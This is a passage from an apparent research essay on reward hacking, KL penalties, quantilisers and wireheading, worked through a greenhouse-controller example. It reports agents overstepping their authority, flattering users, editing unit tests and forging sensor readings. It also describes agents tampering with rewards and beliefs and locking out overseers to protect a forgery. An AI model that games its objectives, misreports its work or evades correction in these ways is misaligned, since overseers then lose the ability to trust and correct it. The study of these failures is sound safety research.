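More recent evidence comes from tasks with a definite end instead of a level to maintain. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 language models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. Across 25,207 runs, the more capable models overstepped more often, with rates of 0.43 to 0.61 in the most capable group. Most of this overstepping was collecting too much data early in the task. At least one run succeeded without overstepping in 86 per cent of the tasks, so it was avoidable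 in most of them. The backup calculation suggests that agents will gather more than a task needs, but they may also do so because asking for everything is easier than working out what they need.

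## What happens when the preferred distribution is badly specified?

If a preferred distribution leaves out something important, the agent can neglect it just as a reward maximiser would. For example, a greenhouse controller can hold the thermometer at 22 degrees all season while mould kills the plants. A distribution centred on ordinary readings does protect against a faulty measure that produces absurdly high scores, but not if the designer calculates the distribution from a faulty reward.

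### Goodhart's law and the definition of reward hacking

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The literature credits it to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective, and a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track.

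They also give what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. It involves two reward functions: the true reward, which represents what the designer wants, and the proxy, which the agent optimises. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

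Switching from π to π′ then improves the proxy but worsens the true result. The definition covers any such switch, even one that no learning algorithm would make.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each is really worth one point. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, an omission is harmless here if the things left out together matter no more than any single thing the proxy rewards.

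Such harmless omissions are rare once the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. If two rewards weight the visits differently, some small change in the visits raises one return and lowers the other. The problem remains when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered. With a finite list of policies, however, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and does not give them all the same return.

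A proxy can be hackable even if it is centred on the right value. In one of their examples, the true reward is a bell curve and the proxy is a step function. Suppose plant growth is 1 at 22 degrees and falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, while the proxy is 1 from 20 to 24 degrees and 0 elsewhere. At 20 degrees the proxy is 1, but growth is only 0.14. An adjustment that leads to either 22 or 18 degrees with equal probability would raise average growth to 0.50, but the controller would reject it because the average proxy value would fall to 0.5.

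*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this definition is too restrictive because almost every proxy fails it. It proposes that a useful definition should cover only proxies that are reasonable to begin with, and should set a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalises this by requiring the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, and defines the proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the grower's daily routine, a controller has hacked its objective when the plants do worse than they did under the grower.

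### When the proxy is a distribution

The theorem about weighted sums doesn't cover an agent that matches its long-run share of readings to C, because a KL divergence is not a weighted sum of visits. But the definition still applies, because it requires only two rankings of policies. Suppose the plants grow better the more often the air is warm, and the grower has mistakenly set C to 70 per cent warm and 30 per cent cool. Going from 90 per cent warm to 70 per cent reduces the divergence from 0.116 to zero but also reduces growth. The two rankings would agree if, for instance, the heater were too weak to keep the air warm more than 70 per cent of the time.

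A preferred distribution changes how the agent treats extreme observations. Suppose a loose wire makes the thermometer read 22,000 degrees whenever the heater vibrates. One such reading gives the warmth maximiser as much reward as a thousand readings of 22, so it has a strong incentive to make the heater vibrate. If the 22-degree controller's C is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the same reading carries a penalty of about 240 million nats. The grower gets this protection without having to know about the loose wire, but a reward that peaks at 22 would provide it too.

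The disadvantage is that the agent gets no credit for unusually good results. If a grower prefers harvests of about 5 kilos per plant, with a standard deviation of 1, a new method that yields 8 kilos receives the same penalty as a disease that cuts the yield to 2.

C also doesn't constrain variables it leaves out. Suppose opening the vent lets in gusts that widen the spread of the readings from 1 degree to 1.5. Keeping the vent shut then lowers the divergence by 0.22 nats at every step, and the readings match C exactly. But the air becomes damp and the plants die, even though the temperature is still 22 degrees. Adding humidity to C would solve this problem, but the same problem could arise with light, carbon dioxide or pests.

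A specification can also include the right variables but weight them slightly wrongly. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), gives an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time waiting in a state that earns nothing. From there it can pass through an intermediate state, where it loses one point, to a goal worth many points, and then it has to wait again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes an average of 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step.

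Suppose the designer gives the intermediate state 5 points because it leads to the goal. Under this proxy, staying there earns 5 points per step, while completing cycles earns only 1.03. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Van Roy attributes the failure to treating a means as an end. He describes a similar case in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where researchers trained an agent on people's choices between short clips of play. The agent climbed a ladder that leads towards a key and then stopped at the top.

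Whether a preferred distribution, C, keeps the agent from getting stuck depends on how the designer obtains it. Suppose an agent tries to match the long-run share of time it spends in each state to C. If C comes from watching somebody do the task well, it gives about 98 per cent to the common state and 1 per cent to each of the others. Staying in the intermediate state then has a divergence of 4.62 and completing cycles has a divergence of zero, so the agent completes cycles. If the designer instead calculates C from the faulty reward with the exponential formula (taking β as 1), staying has a divergence of 95 and completing cycles has one of 98.9, so the agent gets stuck as the reward maximiser did.

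### Staying close to behaviour that people trust

A designer can also limit how unusual the agent's behaviour may be by using a quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over plans that people already trust, ranks the plans by the objective, and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth.

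This gives a bound on harm. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes any one plan at most 1/q times as probable as it was under the base distribution. Provided that harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base:

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base

The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. Suppose the base distribution is the grower's own record of daily plans, and 2 per cent of those plans cause mould because the vent stays shut. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that ranks plans only by temperature might favour those plans, but the chance of mould is at most 20 per cent per day. The grower's habits contain information about ventilation that the grower never wrote down, and a preferred distribution over temperature readings does not include it.

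The bound gets weaker as q falls, and the quantiliser approaches a maximiser as q approaches zero. The bound also gets weaker when the agent chooses many times. If the controller quantilises every ten minutes instead of once a day, each of the 144 choices can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by ten. If the base distribution already carries serious risks, even a small multiple of them may be unacceptable.

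### Language models trained with a KL penalty

Language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are the best-measured systems similar to an agent with a preferred distribution. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then raises the language model's expected reward while penalising it for moving away from the original, or base, model. The penalty gives training a target distribution over the model's outputs rather than over observations. A language model can match this target just by producing the right text, whereas a greenhouse controller's readings also depend on the greenhouse.

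Write π₀(x) for the probability that the base model gives to a text x, and π(x) for the probability after training. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β KL[ π ‖ π₀ ]

Here a large β keeps the model close to the base model. (In the formula that turns a reward into C, β multiplies the reward, so a large β has the opposite effect.) To find the best π, define a new distribution

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x) / β) / Z

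where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β ln π*(x) − β ln π₀(x) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL[ π ‖ π* ]

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is π*, the base model multiplied by exp(reward / β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents, with a whole trajectory in place of a text.

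Suppose the base model answers a grower's question in one of three ways, with the following probabilities and rewards.

| Answer | Reward | Base model | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Helpful | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Flattering | 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

The reward model wrongly scores the flattering answer highest. This mistake makes little difference unless the penalty is weak, in which case the agent mostly gives the flattering answer.

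In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior. The base model is the prior, and exp(reward / β) acts as the likelihood of the evidence. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, π* is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward, since a reward maximiser gains no extra reward by sometimes producing the second-best text. They cite loss of fluency and variety in tasks from translation to story writing. They note that training methods which minimise a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as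 well as RLHF. They therefore attribute RLHF's success to the distribution rather than the maximisation, and they name active inference among the frameworks that avoid collapse.

This is good evidence that a target distribution preserves variety, but weaker evidence about reward hacking, which Korbak and colleagues treat as a separate problem. In their Bayesian view, they distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the right one. A mistake in the reward model becomes part of the target, as the flattering answer does in the table, so better inference only reproduces the mistake more accurately.

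A KL penalty is also a weaker safeguard than a quantiliser against rare disasters. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence from its base of at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If the base gives a disastrous plan a probability of one in a million, the quantiliser can raise that to at most one in 100,000. A policy limited only by a KL divergence of 2.30 nats can raise it to 20 per cent, because the divergence averages over all plans and the probabilities of the others can stay almost the same.

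### What early experiments found

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained proxy reward models on preference labels from a "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. As optimisation against a proxy increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

An explicit KL penalty helped less than the theory might suggest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a finding that, at the same KL distance from the base model, training with the penalty gives more proxy reward than training without it, but no more true reward. It adds that the penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance. PPO, the standard training algorithm, also limits how far each step changes the policy, even without the penalty.

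Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that a KL penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the base model produces a garbled text with probability one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 1,000 points. Raising its probability to 1 per cent adds about 10 points to the expected reward and 0.08 nats of divergence from the base model, even if the other 99 per cent of texts don't improve. With larger errors, the policy can gain more proxy reward with less divergence.

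In the most extreme case, π* does not exist. If rewards under the base model can be arbitrarily large and their probabilities shrink too slowly, Z is infinite and no distribution is proportional to π₀ × exp(reward / β). If a designer instead writes C down directly, for example as a bell curve around 22 degrees, this problem does not arise because the probabilities already add up to one. The result of Kwa and his colleagues therefore counts only against calculating a preferred distribution from an unreliable reward.

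### How much optimisation is enough?

If true reward rises and then falls, one remedy is to stop at the peak. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study this for best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model.

A small calculation shows how best-of-n can fail. Suppose the proxy scores of the answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true reward equals the proxy score up to 0.95 and is zero above that, because those answers exploit errors in the reward model. The average proxy score of the chosen answer is n / (n + 1), and the average true reward is n / (n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. With one answer, the true reward averages 0.45. It peaks at 0.62 with four answers and falls to 0.07 with fifty, when the average proxy score is 0.98.

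Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a class of methods that includes best-of-n, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The theorem allows the true reward to rise steadily, so it does not show that reward hacking is inevitable, although they present it that way. If the reward rises and then falls, it has only one peak. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds that peak from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores.

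The first test used a proxy that was correct except among its highest scores, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. With errors in only the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers, a tuned version that chose among the answers with some randomness got about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n, from around fifty samples onwards. The second test used small proxy models trained on the preferences of an established reward model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. When hacking appeared, tuning kept the true reward at its peak. If a proxy conflicts with the true reward throughout, the best setting ignores the proxy.

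A preferred distribution over proxy scores would do well in the small calculation above. If the system chose, from fifty answers, the one whose score was closest to 0.8, the true reward would average about 0.8, which is better than the peak of best-of-n. But this works because all the errors are at the top of the scale, above 0.8. With a target of 0.97, every answer that met the target would be worthless. Choosing a good target therefore requires some knowledge of where the errors are. HedgeTune similarly needs some true scores before it can choose a setting.

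Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, which they call Goldilocks' law, about agents in general. Their restricted agent maximises λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a base distribution, so a larger λ means stronger optimisation. The base is spread evenly over the best policies that could be chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. They prove that if some of the base policies really are better than others, then however little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive λ give a better true result than the base. The theorem does not provide a way to find that λ. The protection comes from the base distribution, as in a quantiliser.

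### Can a designer specify everything that matters?

Marklund and colleagues also estimate how much a designer would have to specify if the agent's abilities were unlimited. Their lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward is

information ≥ (1 / p) × KL[ safety threshold ‖ v ]

Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. In each environment, an agent that knows the environment can bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. This maximum is averaged over environments for each outcome, and p is the largest of these averages. The second factor compares a coin whose chance of heads is the safety threshold with one whose chance of heads is v, a value slightly above what the agent would achieve by optimising an unrelated objective. Roughly, this factor measures how much information it takes to identify a safe outcome, and 1/p is the number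 of safe outcomes the designer must identify in case some are unattainable.

With a threshold of 0.5, a v of 0.01 and a p of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, the size of a small photograph. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, the authors suggest that a single outcome, including every future prompt and log, might take terabytes to specify, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

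The first version of the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. This is unrealistic because a grower who dislikes mould on Monday will also dislike it on Tuesday. A second version allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but the authors argue that the number of groups to identify can still be enormous. However, if one group contains every week in which the plants survive, and a capable controller can almost always bring about one of those weeks, 1/p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. How alarming the theorem is therefore depends on whether human preferences divide the world into broad, attainable groups or a vast number of narrow ones.

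*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Wang and Huang (2026), takes an approach from economics, modelling an agent that divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation measures. Each aspect i has a true weight wᵢ and, if measured, a reward weight rᵢ. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as if its weight on a measured aspect were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and its weight on an unmeasured one were (1 − λ)wᵢ. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured aspect than would be best, and generally puts in less.

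For example, suppose temperature and humidity matter equally, the controller's evaluation measures only temperature, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of effort is 50 per cent each. If the reward weight equals the true one, the controller puts 80 per cent of its effort into temperature when λ = 0.5 and 99 per cent when λ = 0.9.

A peaked target could help if the agent has even a small concern for humidity. Once the temperature readings match the preferred distribution C, more effort on temperature brings no further benefit, so the agent would direct its remaining effort to humidity. But an active inference agent whose C covers only temperature has no concern for humidity, so it does nothing useful with its spare effort. This agent corresponds to λ = 1, which Wang and Huang exclude.

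They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools. Each tool adds an aspect of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If half of all pairs interact, 4 tools give 7 aspects, 20 give 115, and 100 give 2,575. A designer who can make two checks per tool can check every aspect with 4 tools, but only 35 per cent of them with 20 and 8 per cent with 100. This assumes that each aspect needs its own check. Checking whether the plants are alive would catch many bad interactions at once, though perhaps too late to save the plants.

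Another approach is to trust the objective less where it is likely to be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives a reward less weight when several value estimates diverge or when human raters disagree. Raters often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF studies in which annotators agreed 68 and 72 per cent of the time. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer hacking incidents than with the standard methods tested, but both the tasks and the human raters were simulated.

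The method assumes that errors in the reward are larger where disagreement is larger, which fails when everyone makes the same mistake. If no rater thinks about humidity, all of them will approve of a greenhouse at 22 degrees with the vent shut, and the method will treat the reward as fully reliable. A standard active inference agent has this weakness in a stronger form, because its score G accounts for uncertainty about the state of the greenhouse but treats C as given. G therefore makes no allowance for the possibility that something other than temperature matters.

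### Do active inference agents hack less?

Reward hacking persists in systems trained with rewards. Wang and Huang note that even state-of-the-art systems flatter users and pad their answers. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of agents that modified unit tests (small checks on parts of a program) to improve their benchmark scores. These reports do not compare such systems with an agent that has a preferred distribution.

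Sajid and colleagues compared active inference with reward maximisation in FrozenLake, but they scored every agent on how often it reached the frisbee, which the rewards and preferences also encouraged, so there was no gap between proxy and true objective for either kind of agent to exploit. Pihlakas's grid worlds used peaked objectives, but the learning agents were reinforcement learners and a language model. We can't tell from any of these experiments whether active inference agents hack less than reward maximisers.

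A direct test would give both kinds of agent the same model of the greenhouse, the same planning horizon and the same flawed objective, and judge them by the plants' health. It would need at least three agents: a warmth maximiser, an active inference agent with a C centred on 22 degrees, and a reward maximiser whose reward peaks at 22. The third agent would separate the effect of the peak from the effect of active inference. The test should also include both a faulty sensor that sometimes gives huge readings and a variable, such as humidity, that all three objectives omit. The calculations above suggest that the two agents with a peak would ignore the huge readings, and that all three could let the plants die of mould.

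## Can the agent fake its own preferred observations?

An agent can fake its preferred observations whenever its actions can change its sensor readings. The greenhouse controller could blow warm air across the thermometer instead of heating the beds. Whether it has a reason to do so depends mainly on how sharply C favours warm readings and how much information is lost by faking them.

### The delusion box

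*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies the problem in a very general form. It gives the agent a delusion box, a device that sits between the agent and the world and runs any program the agent sends it. The program can alter each observation from the world before it reaches the agent. The agents are idealised reasoners with unlimited computing power, and they have explored enough to be nearly certain that the box exists. The paper compares four types of agent, which differ in what they count as success.

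- The reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It programs the box to replace the reward with 1.
- The goal-seeking agent succeeds once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and success is worth half as much for each step of delay. It programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
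- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. The box teaches it nothing about the world outside, so it does not keep using it.

Let p be the reinforcement learning agent's probability that the box exists, and r its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step, and not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1 / (2 − r). If r is 0.8, that threshold is 83 per cent. The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence. If the honest route takes ten steps and forging the observations takes three, a probability of just under 1 per cent is enough.

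Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not rigorous proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds two conditions to the last result: the knowledge-seeking agent may prefer the world to the box if it cannot already predict the world and if the box cannot produce random observations, which would surprise the agent forever.

An active inference agent shares features with several of these types. Its preferences over observations resemble a goal, its avoidance of ambiguity favours predictable readings, and its information gain resembles the search for knowledge. It has some protection against the random box, because noise that carries no information about the state doesn't improve G. But the four results don't settle whether it would use a delusion box.

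Researchers often call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a lever instead of eating. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent modify its sensors. Once the agent does so, every reward it receives is about 10¹⁶, the largest number the program can safely handle. The bell-shaped C penalises huge readings from a loose wire, but it doesn't prevent wireheading, because an agent that writes its own readings would write 22.

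### Tampering with rewards, sensors and beliefs

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes reward as the end of a causal chain. The state of the world produces an observation, and a reward function evaluates the observation to produce the reward signal. An agent can interfere at any point in the chain. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an automated system administrator finds a variable in the computer's memory that matches its reward. It raises the variable far above the normal range and encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it. Another agent writes itself a software update with a reward function that always returns the maximum. A surveillance agent that earns reward for low crime short-circuits its cameras so that it sees no crime.

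The first two cases have a remedy. The agent predicts the observations that a plan would bring and evaluates them with its current reward function. It then gains nothing by planning to rewrite that function, because the new function isn't used in the evaluation. Everitt and Hutter show that for an ordinary reward maximiser, any history with the maximum reward signal at every step is optimal, however the agent obtained it. For an agent with the remedy, a history is optimal only if the current reward function rates it as optimal.

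The remedy helps much less with the surveillance agent, because the agent tampers with its observations before the reward function evaluates them. The present function rewards a black screen just as it would reward an empty street.

Active inference planners already include a version of the remedy, since they score predicted observations with their current C. The greenhouse controller therefore gains nothing by planning to replace C with a preference for cold. But if its preferences are over thermometer readings, tampering with the thermometer is an obvious way to score well, because the score depends on how closely the readings match C, not on the actual air temperature.

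An agent can also tamper with its beliefs. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents whose reward depends on what they believe about the state. Such an agent might change the model that turns its observations into beliefs. The greenhouse controller, for example, could retrain its model until a cool reading counted as evidence of warm air. The solution is again for the agent to evaluate the future with its present model, as if it will keep using that model. They find that an agent that plans this way has no reason to influence later models, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

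Most of this work is theoretical. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes wireheading as the kind of reward hacking that involves the measurement process, and notes that there have been few empirical demonstrations of it.

### When the controller heats its own thermometer

Suppose the controller can heat either the greenhouse or only the thermometer. Heating the greenhouse makes the air warm 90 per cent of the time, and the thermometer shows the true state. Heating only the thermometer always produces a warm reading. Neither plan has any ambiguity, so G equals the KL divergence of the readings from C. The table compares G with the average surprisal of the readings, which is the expected cost for an agent whose reward is ln C.

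| C(warm) | G, honest | G, forging | Cost under ln C, honest | Cost under ln C, forging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.021 | 0.051 | 0.346 | 0.051 |
| 0.99 | 0.144 | 0.010 | 0.470 | 0.010 |

When C(warm), the preferred probability of a warm observation, is 0.95, the active inference controller heats the greenhouse, while the reward maximiser forges the observation. At 0.99, both forge it. The incentive to forge is therefore weaker when preferences are soft than when they are sharp.

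The difference between the two values of G has a simple form. If honest heating works with probability p,

G(honest) − G(forging) = (1 − p) × ln[ C(warm) / C(cool) ] − H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the honest readings. The first term is the extra penalty for the cool readings that honest heating sometimes produces. The second is the credit for how varied the honest readings are. The agent prefers forging when the first term is larger than the second. For p = 0.9, this happens when C(warm) is above 0.963.

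The threshold falls as the heater becomes less reliable, from 0.996 when honest heating succeeds 99 per cent of the time to 0.885 at 70 per cent and 0.80 at 50 per cent. A controller with C(warm) at 0.95 therefore heats the greenhouse on a mild night. On a freezing night, when the heater can warm the air only half the time, honest heating scores 0.830 and forging still scores 0.051. The controller picks the lower score, so it forges instead of heating when the plants most need heat.

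Even on the mild night, honest heating only narrowly beats forging. If the thermometer gives the wrong reading one time in 200, honest heating scores 0.055, which is worse than forging. The calculation also leaves out electricity. Warming a thermometer takes less power than warming a greenhouse, so an agent that prefers low consumption would have another reason to forge.

A grower could widen the margin between honest heating and forging by making C softer. With C(warm) at 0.7, honest heating scores 0.116 and forging 0.357, where lower is better. But this controller prefers a greenhouse that is warm seven times in ten to one that is warm nine times in ten, so the grower has discouraged forging by asking for less of the warmth the plants need.

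Once the controller has forged its readings, it also has a reason to protect the forgery. With C(warm) at 0.99, a grower who moves the thermometer out of the warm air raises G by about 0.134 nats per step, or about 1,340 nats over 10,000 steps. Locking the greenhouse door could prevent that increase. Ring and Orseau found a similar incentive when they let the environment modify an agent's code. In a simple case, a reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box had the same best strategy as an agent whose only goal was to survive with its code intact. The reinforcement learning agent could already give itself full reward, so the only remaining threat was a change to its code.

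### Does the value of information keep the agent honest?

The honest controller's G of 0.021 is the average surprisal of its readings, 0.346, minus an information gain of 0.325. Forging has no information gain, because the thermometer reads "warm" whatever the air temperature is. The difference in information gain is the only reason the controller does not forge its readings when C(warm) is 0.95.

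The information term does not penalise forgeries that preserve information. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models tampering as a function that turns the true reward into the observed one. One such function returns the same value whatever the true reward is, just as heating the thermometer gives the same reading whatever the true temperature is. Another could shift every reading by the same amount. Suppose the unheated greenhouse stays near 9 degrees, with the same spread that C gives to readings around 22. If the controller recalibrates the thermometer to add 13 degrees, the readings match C exactly. The controller loses no information, because it can subtract 13 to get the true temperature. Risk and ambiguity are both zero, and G is as low as it can be, even though the heater is off.

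A second thermometer can also remove the protection. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less reason to tamper with the observations that determine its reward when it also needs them for planning, and more reason when the reward function uses a separate channel. Suppose C(warm) is 0.95 for the first thermometer, while the controller has no preference about the second, which is accurate. If the controller forges a warm reading by heating only the first thermometer, the air has a 20 per cent chance of being warm. G is then 0.714 for honest heating and 0.244 for forging, so the controller forges. It was honest with one thermometer, but now it can get its preferred readings from the first and its information from the second.

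Curiosity can give an agent a reason to tamper. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or just on the number somebody types at a keyboard. The agent can gain by trying to take control of the keyboard, because the result shows which is true and lets it choose the better strategy. An active inference agent that is unsure how its thermometer works has a similar reason to experiment.

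*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns* addresses this problem with an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently credible model predicts. If one such model predicts that seizing the keyboard would earn little reward because the operators would be unhappy, the agent gives the plan that low value and has no reason to try it. This works only if the agent finds that model credible enough to consider.

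### Preferences over states

A designer can also define C over the air temperature instead of the readings. Suppose again that if the controller heats only the thermometer, the air has a 20 per cent chance of being warm. The effect of the new C depends on whether the controller's model distinguishes a warm thermometer from warm air.

| C(warm air) | G, honest | G, forging, if the model represents the tampering | G, forging, if it does not |
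|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.021 | 1.906 | 0.051 |
| 0.99 | 0.144 | 3.186 | 0.010 |

If the model represents the tampering, forging a warm reading scores far worse than actually heating the greenhouse, even when C is sharp. If it does not, the controller sees that blowing air at the thermometer is always followed by a warm reading and wrongly concludes that this always warms the greenhouse. The scores are then exactly the same as with preferences over readings, and the plants still freeze.

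Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, developed this defence in reply to Ring and Orseau. His agent first learns a model of its environment and then calculates its utility from the variables in the model. His main example has three on/off variables, one of which the agent's sensors never show. The agent scores a point whenever its action matches the hidden variable, and it can overwrite both of its sensors. The variables usually follow a repeating cycle, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them takes the wrong value. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model will not overwrite its sensors, because it needs them to detect these errors and keep track of the hidden variable.

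Hibbard acknowledges that if the cycle never slipped, the agent could predict everything and would have no reason to keep observing. He also gives worked examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. Another difficulty is that the designer must describe the right variable before the agent has learned its model. For instance, a grower might write "the temperature that the thermometer measures", and the controller might match this to the temperature of the air within a centimetre of the thermometer. Warming only that air would then satisfy the preference without any deception.

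*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies to worries about inaccurate models by saying that such models cause serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself. This is true of very bad models, but a controller's model can predict thermometer readings almost perfectly and still omit the one fact that matters here.

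The controller can learn that fact only if another observation shows the difference, such as wilted seedlings or a second thermometer's reading. The second thermometer, which gave a controller with preferences over readings an incentive to forge, can therefore discourage forging by a controller with preferences over states. Everitt and colleagues make the more general point that rewards based on beliefs work only if the observations sometimes reveal progress on the task.

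People can also supply the missing evidence. Everitt and Hutter consider a system that keeps learning its reward function from human feedback. An agent that games the reward function may have to find a new trick after each correction, which makes tampering less worthwhile. But the feedback must be reliable, and an agent that controls its sensors may be able to interfere with that too.

### Fixed priors and conflicting preferences

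Biology suggests another defence. Animals whose preferred sensations had little to do with survival left few descendants, so evolution may have given the survivors good preferences and fixed the most basic ones, such as the preference for a normal body temperature. Fixing C, the agent's preferred distribution of observations, prevents one kind of failure, in which an agent gets used to the cold and comes to prefer it.

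Fixing C does not prevent forging, since C was fixed in all the calculations above. Evolution acts on the whole animal, including its sensors and what it can do to them. An animal that kept its temperature receptors warm while its body froze would die, however good its preferences were. A greenhouse controller faces no comparable selection unless growers check the plants and replace the controllers that fail.

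Fixed preferences also fit people poorly, because we are often unsure what we want. One answer is that preferences are fixed only in the deepest layers of a model. The layers closer to the senses change quickly and behave more like ordinary forecasts. On this view, people are sure that they need warmth but can be unsure how to get it.

More speculatively, the inconsistency itself may be a defence. If an agent switches between conflicting sets of preferences, a forgery that satisfies one set may leave another unsatisfied. Suppose half of the greenhouse controller's decisions follow preferences about the thermometer and the other half follow preferences about a camera that shows whether the seedlings are healthy. With sharp preferences, it forges half the time and heats the greenhouse the other half, which is better for the plants than forging all the time.

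But a consistent controller with both preferences would do better still. Suppose C gives a probability of 0.99 to a warm reading and, independently, 0.99 to a healthy picture, and the seedlings look healthy exactly when the air is warm. Heating the greenhouse then scores 0.614 and heating only the thermometer scores 3.196. Lower scores are better, so the controller always heats the greenhouse. The second instrument provides this protection only until the controller finds a way to fake the picture as well.

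Human behaviour also has simpler explanations. People often fool themselves, so it isn't clear that their inconsistency protects them much. When they refuse to fool themselves, it may be because they care about the real thing and want their impressions to match it. That is a preference over states, and it depends on a model that can distinguish the real thing from an imitation.

### When the preferred observation is the reward

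Some active inference designs treat the environment's reward signal as an observation and set C to favour high values. These designs have the same delusion box problem as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent, which receives its reward as one part of its observation. That agent can set the reward to 1 and leave the rest of the observation as it was.

An active inference agent with the same two-part observation can do the same. If C gives the maximum reward a probability of 0.99, forging the reward leaves a penalty of only 0.010 nats. The agent loses any information that only the reward signal would have given it, but it can still read the thermometer, so the information term does little to discourage the forgery. Scoring plans with the current C does not prevent the forgery either, because that C already assigns a high probability to the forged signal.

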